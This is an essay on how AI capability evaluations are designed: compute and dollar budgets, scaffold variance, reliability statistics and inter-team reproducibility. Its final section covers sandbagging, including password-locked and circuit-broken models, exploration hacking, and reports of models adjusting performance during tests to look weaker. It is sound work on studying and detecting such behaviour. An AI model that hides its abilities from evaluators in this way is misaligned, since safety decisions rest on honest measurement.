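AISI is working on a definition of "minimum informative budgets", based on whether a model's reach has stopped rising as its budget grows. If a model solves 40 tasks in at least two of five runs at 5 million tokens, 52 at 10 million, and the same 52 at 20 and 40 million, then 10 million tokens would be enough to inform a judgment about its reach. A low score at that budget would be evidence of a weak model, whereas a low score at 5 million could result from too small a token budget.

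An evaluator can find this budget only by testing above it, so the method saves money mainly on later tests. But later models may need more tokens. Judging by the June study, about 16,000 tokens would be enough for HealthBench, but 50 million were not enough for any of the ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks. A plateau is also specific to the scaffold used. If a model keeps repeating its answer, its reach will stop rising however many tokens remain.

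Irregular proposed a different way to choose a budget, based on cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that 5 of 100 runs succeed with a cap of $2 per run, 40 with a cap of $10, and 45 with a cap of $50. The cost per success would be about $40, $19 and $67 respectively. It is highest with the $50 cap because each of the 55 failures costs $50. The $10 cap has the lowest cost per success, so it suits a question about what an attacker could do economically. But it would miss the five additional successes found with the $50 cap, which matter if one success is enough to cause a disaster.

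Statistical error makes the choice harder, because a reader who picks a budget after seeing the whole curve may pick a point that is high or low by luck. The margin of error therefore has to hold at every budget at once. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studies curves in which the budget is the number of answers a model gives before a checker picks the best. For a benchmark of 100 questions, one standard design needs 192,000 answers to measure 64 budgets to within about three points. The paper's own method needed 79,133 answers in a new study. A curve made from single long runs needs fewer, because each run supplies a result at every budget, but the five runs per task in the June study still leave a wide margin of error for any one task.

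Testing a model can also take hours or days, because models can work on a task for that long, as Palazzolo reported in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* in July 2026. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, and it avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs in trials on public benchmarks. The software doesn't shorten the individual runs at the high-compute end of the curve.

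### Tokens or dollars

Equal token budgets don't represent equal effort. On a chip design benchmark, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. This may be a fair comparison of how well each model uses its tokens, but a million tokens from a large model can cost far more than a million from a small one. Companies also count tokens differently. *DecompGym* (2026) follows each company's definitions of stored input and reasoning tokens. Its rankings of eleven models by tokens and by working time had a correlation of only 0.47.

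The obvious alternative to plotting capability against compute is to plot it against money. Kassianik and colleagues plotted success against a dollar cap for attack and defence tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. On questions about a recorded attack, raising its cap from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

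A dollar axis can also include costs that a token axis leaves out. METR (2026) let agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and plotted their progress against total spending. Experiments accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a token axis would have missed most of the spending. Using dollars also let METR draw a curve for human researchers on the same graph. METR calls the point where the two curves cross the "expenditure horizon". Beyond that budget, people achieve more than the agent for the same money.

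But prices change, so an attack that costs $1,000 with a model today may cost $100 with the same model next year. The dollar curve would then move to the left, while the token curve would stay the same. If evaluators publish the token counts, the prices and the date together, readers can redraw the curve.

Neither axis shows a model's capability if the model refuses the task. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges, so its curve is zero at every budget. They attribute this result to the model's safeguards, not to a lack of ability.

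### Who picks the right answer

In the June study, correctness feedback made a large difference on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing further answers added 25 points with feedback and nine without. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the task. An attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so feedback is realistic for hacking, but someone asking for expert advice has no set of correct answers to check it against. McFadyen and colleagues recommend feedback mainly for work with an outside check, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

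Even their curves without feedback reflect some help, because a run earns credit if any of its answers is correct. A real user would have to know which one to keep. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A curve of this kind can never go down, because a task stays solved once the model has solved it. Real performance can fall as the budget grows. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split a final score into two factors:

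final score = (chance that at least one answer is correct) × (chance of submitting a correct one if so)

Extra attempts can only raise the first factor, but they can lower the second. Yang and colleagues gave five inexpensive models 100 programming problems each. When a model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples, 31 of the 500 results improved over a single attempt and none got worse. When it wrote three programs and judged them itself, with twice the budget, the average score was 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. Much of the loss came from judging steps that returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a 3.6-point gain with the same budget.

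An evaluator could therefore publish two curves, one for the best answer the model produced and one for the answer it would have submitted. The first suits tasks where the user can easily check answers, and the second suits all other tasks.

### Effort that the axis leaves out

A curve over tokens holds the scaffold constant, but changing the scaffold can move a score by more than 40 points at the same reasoning effort. The June study used one simple scaffold throughout, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound. An evaluator who spends a month improving the scaffold gets a different curve, but the token axis doesn't measure that work.

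An earlier idea offers a common unit for such improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique, such as a prompt, a tool or a scaffold, in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
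3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to match the second result without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

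The gain is less of a common unit than it looks, because it depends on the test. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, so many of their figures are only lower bounds. Repeating the calculation for a new model would require a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outside evaluators rarely have. The gain also leaves out human labour, so two teams could reach the same gain even if one worked for a week and the other for a year.

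A similar ratio is easier to calculate from capability curves. If a plain scaffold needs 20 million tokens to reach a score that a better one reaches with 5 million, the better scaffold reduces the tokens needed by a factor of four. But the ratio doesn't exist if the plain scaffold's curve levels off below that score, as it would if the scaffold lacked a tool the task requires.

Evaluators can roughly convert between training compute and the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a tenfold saving in training compute requires about 25 times as much compute when the model runs. At that rate, a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would improve performance about as much as using ten times as many tokens. However, the rate varies between tasks, and MIRI finds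 that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, after which adding more cannot replace the technique.

Evaluators can instead draw a separate curve for each scaffold. This shows readers how much the scaffold matters at each budget, but it brings back the problem of choosing p, because evaluators still have to decide which scaffolds to include and how much work to put into each.

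## The case for sampling many procedures and reporting the spread

Supporters of the sampling view doubt that anyone can single out the right procedure p. They see any one prompt or scaffold as a draw from the many that a competent evaluator might have used, so they think an evaluator should test several and report how much the conclusions depend on the choice. If a model scores 48%, 55% and 62% in three scaffolds, the evaluator reports an average of 55% and a standard deviation of seven points. Another team can draw three different scaffolds from the same range and expect a similar average and spread, so the two results can agree.

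### Many wordings of one prompt

Researchers first tried this with prompts, which are easy to produce in large numbers. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite the instructions for 10 simple language tasks and 15 harder ones, and checked the results by hand. This left about 200 valid wordings per task, which they tried on up to 16 open models. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger model's by 46.

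These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the few tests on recent models found much smaller effects. The method is still useful, partly because it takes little human work. Between 84% and 90% of the automatic rewordings were correct, and leaving the faulty ones in hardly changed the rankings.

Running every prompt on every question would take a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that runs only some of the combinations and estimates the rest from patterns across prompts and questions. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with about as much compute as two ordinary evaluations.

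### Generalizability theory

Scaffolds are harder to create in large numbers, so an evaluator needs to know how many are enough. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, can be used to calculate that number.

Suppose a school wants to rank students by their essays. The students, whom the school wants to tell apart, are the object of measurement. The essay topics and the graders are facets, which are conditions that could have been different. A harsh grader who marks every essay lowers all the grades but doesn't affect the ranking. A grader who likes long sentences changes the ranking, because some students write them and others don't. The theory estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from each source. These amounts are called variance components.

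For AI agents, the models take the place of the students, and the tasks and scaffolds are the facets. As a small example, the table shows the percentage of 15 customer-service tasks that each model completed in the τ-bench test by Zhang and colleagues.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 73 | 67 | 67 |
| Few-shot | 73 | 53 | 60 |
| Act | 67 | 60 | 67 |
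| ReAct | 53 | 47 | 40 |

All three models did worst in ReAct. A shift that all models share is a main effect of the scaffold, like the harsh grader's effect on scores. Sonnet led Haiku by seven points with tool calling and by 20 with the few-shot scaffold. A change in the gap between models is an interaction between model and scaffold. But this change amounts to two tasks in single runs, so it may be chance, which the theory counts as residual variance.

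Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agent leaderboards. For models M, tasks I and scaffolds A, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = var(M) / [var(M) + var(IM)/nᵢ + var(MA)/nₐ + var(e)/(nᵢ × nₐ)]

where nᵢ is the number of tasks and nₐ the number of scaffolds. Here var(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. The other terms are variation that could change the ranking: some models suit particular tasks (IM), some suit particular scaffolds (MA), and the rest is residual (e). Main effects of the scaffold do not appear, because they shift every model equally. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between the models' scores in the test and the scores they would get on average over all the tasks and scaffolds the test is supposed to represent.

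Since each run either succeeds or fails, the variances are on the log-odds scale, where 0 is a 50% chance of success and 1 is about a 73% chance. On this scale, pass-or-fail results have a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Suppose var(M) and var(IM) are both 1, var(MA) is 0.5, and there are 100 tasks. With one scaffold,

reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033) = 0.65

It rises to 0.84 with three scaffolds, but only to 0.67 with one scaffold and unlimited tasks, because more tasks don't reduce var(MA).

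The formula also lets evaluators compare ways of dividing a fixed number of runs. With 300 runs per model, reliability is 0.66 for one scaffold on 300 tasks, 0.84 for three scaffolds on 100 tasks and 0.91 for ten scaffolds on 30 tasks. Using several scaffolds therefore doesn't require more runs, although someone has to get each one working.

### Reliability on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated the variances from 29,923 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting one model at two reasoning efforts as two. The table's last two columns give the reliability of model rankings, and these values fit the formula with a single scaffold.

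| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Pairs tested | Reliability | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 3 | 56 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 17 | 3 | 37 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 2 | 25 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 3 | 42 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 26 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 13 | 2 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
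| GAIA | 21 | 2 | 34 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 2 | 30 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 2 | 23 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The same benchmarks ranked complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. A customer who will buy the model and scaffold together cares about any advantage the scaffold gives, so for systems, variance from the scaffold counts as part of the quantity being measured rather than as error. If the invented example also includes a scaffold main effect with a variance of 0.5 and a task-scaffold interaction with a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.97 for systems and still 0.65 for models in one scaffold.

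Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two scaffolds, drawn independently, agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks:

[var(M) + var(IM)/nᵢ] / [var(M) + var(IM)/nᵢ + var(MA) + var(e)/nᵢ]

In the invented example it is also about 0.65. On the real benchmarks it ranged from 0.151 for Online Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score much. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. A single scaffold could therefore mislead an evaluator who is watching for one particular dangerous task, even if the overall score is stable.

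Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1 on every benchmark. Adding scaffolds would help more. At the central estimates, reaching a reliability of 0.8 with unlimited tasks would take four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini, nine on GAIA and 23 on Online Mind2Web. Evaluators can also sample several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading one task budget over all nine benchmarks, instead of concentrating it on one, would raise the reliability of a ranking across different kinds of tasks from 0.44 to 0.75.

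The estimates for single benchmarks are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and many models ran in just one of them. Judging by the counts in the table, only one of the 13 models on USACO ran in both scaffolds, and only two of the 24 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. With so little overlap, the estimate of var(MA) depends heavily on the statistical method's assumptions. Even for Online Mind2Web, where ten of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, the 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability is 0.004 to 0.577. SciCode's high figure also warrants caution, because every model solved fewer than 10% of its tasks and the log-odds scale magnifies differences between very low scores.

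*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to safety tests with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and ran into the same problem. Its reliability estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to very good.

### A smaller role for the scaffold

Leaderboards with more overlap between models and scaffolds suggest that model rankings depend less on the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) divided the variation in agents' ability among the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 143 leaderboard entries and 62,682 attempts, the model accounted for 88%, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5% among the 35 entries where every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models.

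With these variances, Hardy and colleagues' formula gives a ranking from one scaffold and unlimited tasks a reliability of 0.96 on Terminal-Bench and 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified. Their own figure for their smaller version of SWE-bench Verified is 0.55.

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of models. Bulut's SWE-bench data cover three years of submissions, with scores from 0.4% to 79%, and this wide range of abilities makes var(M) large. Hardy and colleagues warn that a group of similar frontier models makes it small. Reliability therefore depends on both the benchmark and the set of models, and a test that easily separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one may be unable to rank this year's best five. The two SWE-bench estimates also rest on little data. Bulut's interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%, and including two faulty result files would have increased the estimated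 pair variance more than fivefold. Like Liu and colleagues, Bulut does not treat the effects as causal.

Bulut's results give the fixed-procedure view some support. For 25 models, Bulut compared each model's ability in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's standard scaffold, with an estimate from other scaffolds only. The correlation was 0.95, so one standard scaffold ranked this wide range of models nearly as well as many scaffolds would have.

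The scaffold's share of the variance is small only because the models differ from one another much more, and the choice of scaffold can still change one model's score substantially. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold and pair variances add up to 0.32, which is a standard deviation of about 0.57 on the log-odds scale. If a model solves a task half the time in an average scaffold, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise its success rate to about 64%.

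### Scores and thresholds

A safety threshold applies to the score itself, so main effects matter too. Hardy and colleagues give a second formula for this case, which they call absolute reliability:

var(M) / [var(M) + (var(I) + var(IM))/nᵢ + (var(A) + var(MA))/nₐ + (var(IA) + var(e))/(nᵢ × nₐ)]

Absolute reliability also counts task difficulty (I), the scaffold's main effect (A) and their interaction (IA) as error. With the earlier invented values, a var(I) of 4 and 100 tasks, absolute reliability is 0.48 for one scaffold and 0.72 for three, compared with 0.65 and 0.84 for rankings. On the real data, absolute reliability was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks have too little signal to score models reliably in absolute terms. If a rule names one scaffold and applies only to the model in that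 scaffold, the scaffold's effects no longer count as error.

Whether var(I) counts as error depends on which tasks the score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. A model's result on 100 hacking tasks has a narrower margin of error if the claim is about those 100 tasks than if it is about hacking tasks in general. Two teams with identical data could therefore correctly report different margins of error.

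Keller and colleagues show that generalized accuracy can be estimated with generalized linear mixed models, which treat the difficulty of each question as a random draw. Hardy and colleagues use the same kind of model. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method gave similar averages to simpler methods and narrower margins of error, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which the models averaged about 83%. On the first set, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but answered each question fairly consistently. On the second, the questions were more alike in difficulty and the answers to each were less consistent. Making the first score more precise would take more questions, while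 repeated runs would improve the precision of the second.

### Evaluators as one more facet

The theory allows facets other than tasks and scaffolds, so if several teams test the same models, the team is also a facet. A team that gets higher scores from every model adds a main effect, and a team that knows one developer's models especially well adds an interaction between model and evaluator, var(ME). For rankings, the formula gains the term var(ME)/nₑ, where nₑ is the number of teams. If var(ME) is 0.3, the coefficient for the test with three scaffolds and 100 tasks falls from 0.84 to 0.67 when a single team runs it.

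Laboratories that test materials have long separated their own effect from ordinary error. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the international standard ISO 5725, describes a result as the sum of three terms:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general average, B is the laboratory's own bias and e is random error within the laboratory. The variance of e is the repeatability variance. Adding the variance of B gives the reproducibility variance, which covers results from different laboratories. Part 2 of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) estimates both variances by having every laboratory measure the same sample several times.

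The design transfers easily to AI evaluation. Suppose four teams follow one specification and each test the same model three times.

| Team | Three scores (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 60, 62 | 60 |
| B | 51, 53, 55 | 53 |
| C | 64, 66, 68 | 66 |
| D | 59, 61, 63 | 61 |

The variance within each team is 4, so the repeatability standard deviation is 2 points. The variance of the four averages is 28.7. This includes 4/3 from random error that remains after averaging three runs, so the variance between teams is 27.3. The reproducibility variance is 27.3 + 4 = 31.3, which gives a reproducibility standard deviation of 5.6 points.

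If the errors are roughly normal, then 95% of the time two runs by the same team should differ by less than about 5.5 points, and single runs by two different teams by less than about 15.5. Each team would see its own scores agree closely and could easily believe its result was accurate to within a few points, because rerunning the test would not reveal its own B.

Four teams are too few to estimate precisely how much teams vary. The standard deviation of the team averages is estimated at 5.4 points, but its 95% interval would run from about 3 to 20. Two scaffolds give an even less precise estimate of how much scaffolds vary.

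ISO limits its standard to results on a continuous scale and assumes that everyone measures identical items in the same way. A success rate over many tasks is roughly continuous, but a single pass or fail is not. If a company updates the model between two teams' tests, the teams are not measuring identical items.

The leaderboard studies do not isolate the evaluator's effect. One group maintains the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and on SWE-bench Verified a scaffold's developers usually also choose its settings. The closest evidence is Bulut's test on 24 SWE-bench entries, most of which repeated the model and scaffold of another entry. Predictions of their scores from the other entries were off by 4.6 points on average, but the 95% intervals contained the measured ability only 58% of the time. Something besides measurement error therefore varied between entries listed under the same model and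 scaffold. Bulut suggests run-to-run variation, different scaffold versions and different numbers of attempts as possible causes.

### Whether the average is the right quantity

Supporters of the maximal view can object that danger depends on the best scaffold an attacker could find, and that even a reliable average over scaffolds doesn't measure what a model can do with that one.

A model's average and maximum scores across prompt wordings can differ a great deal. In Mizrahi and colleagues' experiment, two models tied for first place on a rhyming task, with 74% accuracy, when each had its best wording, but their averages over all wordings were 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum for a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product, and the average for a developer who wants to show that a new model is robust. Someone planning an attack is in much the same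 position as the company, so the maximum is the more relevant score for that case too.

The spread of scores provides some of the information that the average leaves out. Suppose a model's scores across scaffolds are roughly normal, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of eight percentage points, and the safety threshold is 60%. About 11% of scaffolds would exceed the threshold, even though the average is well below it. Someone who tried ten scaffolds at random would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one that exceeds the threshold.

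Evaluators could instead report the best score in their sample, but that score depends on the sample size. In this example, the expected best score is 57% with three scaffolds, 62% with ten and 66% with 30. The 95th percentile, by contrast, is about 63% whether a team draws ten scaffolds or 30, so two teams can hope to agree on it. PromptEval estimates such percentiles for prompts. With only two or three scaffolds, a 95th percentile would depend almost entirely on the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

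Even a good estimate of the percentile describes only scaffolds like those in the sample, and a determined attacker can keep improving a scaffold until it beats them all. One way to allow for this is to sample teams instead of scaffolds. Several teams would each get the best score they could from the model within the same cap on effort, and the report would give the average and spread of those scores. This combines the maximal view with ISO's design and would show how much a "best effort" depends on who makes it. But it would multiply the cost of the most expensive kind of evaluation by the number of teams.

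### Which scaffolds to draw from

Random sampling needs a population to draw from. Pollsters can use a list of voters, but nobody has a list of all reasonable scaffolds, or a rule for what belongs on it. People selected the 13 scaffolds that Hardy and colleagues treat as draws from contemporary evaluation and orchestration systems. Most benchmarks on the leaderboard have one general scaffold and one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

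One of the three τ-bench scaffolds in the data is the few-shot scaffold that leaked test tasks. The leaderboard's maintainers excluded it, but Hardy and colleagues list it among their scaffolds. Few people would call a scaffold that leaks answers a reasonable draw. It is harder to judge a default scaffold that nobody has adapted to the model, or one that lets a stuck command run until the deadline.

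The choice of which procedures to include can matter more than the sampling. Suppose a model scores 60%, 62% and 64% in three well-maintained scaffolds, and 30% and 34% in two that handle its tool calls badly. Two teams could both follow the instruction to sample several scaffolds and report the spread, yet get very different results. A team that includes all five reports an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 17 points. A team that first checks whether each scaffold works with the model, and leaves out the two that don't, reports an average of 62% and a standard deviation of two points.

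A specification can reduce this disagreement by stating which scaffolds qualify. It might include every public scaffold that had a release in the past year and whose tools pass a short test with the model, and have the evaluator draw five at random. Hardy and colleagues suggest sampling within a defined family of scaffolds but leave this to future work. The population of prompts is easier to define, because Mizrahi and colleagues' rewriting method can define it, and another team can run the method to produce a fresh sample.

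Evaluators could also publish a fixed list of, say, five named scaffolds instead of treating scaffolds as a sample from a larger population. Every team would use all five and report each score along with the average. Variation between scaffolds would not count as sampling error, and teams could compare results directly. But the margin of error would apply only to those five scaffolds and would not indicate how the model might perform in a sixth.

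## Whether an evaluator can show that elicitation was sufficient

An evaluator can try five scaffolds, a hundred prompts and 50 million tokens and still miss the protocol that would have worked. Safety decisions mostly rest on failures to elicit a capability, which, unlike successes, are not conclusive.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, an instruction to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French-English dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator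 would have to show that no reasonable prompt elicits it.

A model may score below its ability for mundane reasons. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also be sandbagging, perhaps because it recognises that it is being tested and has a reason to look weak. In either case, the evaluator needs an argument for why the low score is still an upper bound on what the model could do.

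### Assumptions that turn a low score into a bound

Redwood Research sets out one such argument for prompting and another for fine-tuning. The prompting argument concerns a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, such as reluctance to cause harm, imitating what a person would say, and sandbagging. It then argues that helpful-only training has removed most of them. This is plausible for reluctance to cause harm, which would show up during training if the training data included some dangerous tasks. It is less plausible for sandbagging that occurs only on a few strategically important tasks, so the developer must argue separately that such sandbagging is unlikely.

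Redwood suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores continue the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. The first is harder to obtain than it used to be. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, cite research in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems. They also trained a strong model to imitate a weaker one, and its scores showed no suspicious pattern.

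The fine-tuning argument needs three assumptions, all of which must hold:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises underperformance.
- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

Training can fail to remove sandbagging when the training tasks differ from the test tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the sandbagging never occurs during training, so training does not correct it. The developer could make the training tasks more like the test tasks, but then training might teach the model the skill the test is meant to measure.

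The second assumption fails if human graders can't tell the model's best work from mediocre work, or if human demonstrators can't produce work as good as the model's best. People and models may also need different strategies. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than it could.

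The third assumption can fail if there are too few demonstrations, or if the model sandbags so rarely that it barely affects the training signal. Reinforcement learning can also fail because it rewards a model for its own successful attempts, so a model that never tries a promising strategy is never rewarded for it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) trained models to avoid successful strategies, and they resisted elicitation on biosecurity and AI research tasks while maintaining their performance on unrelated ones.

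### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can test these assumptions by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with "password-locked" models. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on strong answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. They could then measure a model's full ability with the password and check how much of that ability each elicitation method recovered without the password.

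A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. The lock also spread to a subject left out of the locking data, but demonstrations from that subject were not very effective and did not reduce the number of examples needed to unlock the model.

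Poor demonstrations limited the locked model's score, no matter how many were used. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outscored Llama but often stayed far below its own score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Evaluators will face the same problem with any model that is better at a task than the people or models available to demonstrate it.

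Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain errors in it. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that the locked model gave few correct answers to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used a harder test, which added "circuit breaking" to the password lock. Circuit breaking is a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in this test, but steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity, could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning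 worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how far evaluators can rely on that recommendation. Le and colleagues made eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and measured

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

On multiple-choice science questions, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% on average, depending on the model. On a circuit-broken model, it recovered at most 19%.

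Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the models from *The Elicitation Game* in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The models are a base version of Mistral and a version trained to follow instructions, each with both kinds of lock. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the fine-tuning figures averaged over five trials.

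| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

Niyigaba and colleagues found that prompting beat fine-tuning on both of their password-locked models, whereas Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the locked capability in theirs. The two teams used different models, and Niyigaba and colleagues may have used too few demonstrations, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning a model is therefore not enough to show that elicitation was sufficient. An evaluator who only fine-tuned the password-locked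 instruct model would have reported 18%, although the model reached 51% with five examples in the prompt.

The best method also varied between models that had no lock, only an instruction and an incentive to answer badly. On MMLU, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning all parameters gave averages of 64% for Qwen and 68% for Mistral. An evaluator who found prompting sufficient for Qwen and then relied on it for Mistral would have greatly underestimated Mistral.

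Taylor and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.3 70B to hide abilities, and these are the largest models with a trained-in lock. One copy imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks. The other underperformed only on hacking challenges, where it hid 13 percentage points of its performance. A separate team that didn't know how the models had been trained tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. The results were unreliable, and the model imitating Llama 3.1 8B gained less from the prompts than some models that weren't hiding any abilities.

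Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the same task recovered the full hidden performance of both models. Demonstrations of other tasks usually helped the model that underperformed broadly but barely helped the one that underperformed only on hacking. Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, had worked on the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* but produced no gain here. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used anti-refusal data much closer to the test tasks.

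### Whether planted abilities resemble real failures

A model's real failure to show a capability may be harder to reverse than one deliberately trained into it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked model can follow a simple rule, while a real model's performance might depend on context in more complicated ways. Their locked models had also been trained to perform well at the task, which probably made the hidden behaviour easier to recover. As a check, they trained tiny models that had the lock from the start. Although these needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, they could still be unlocked.

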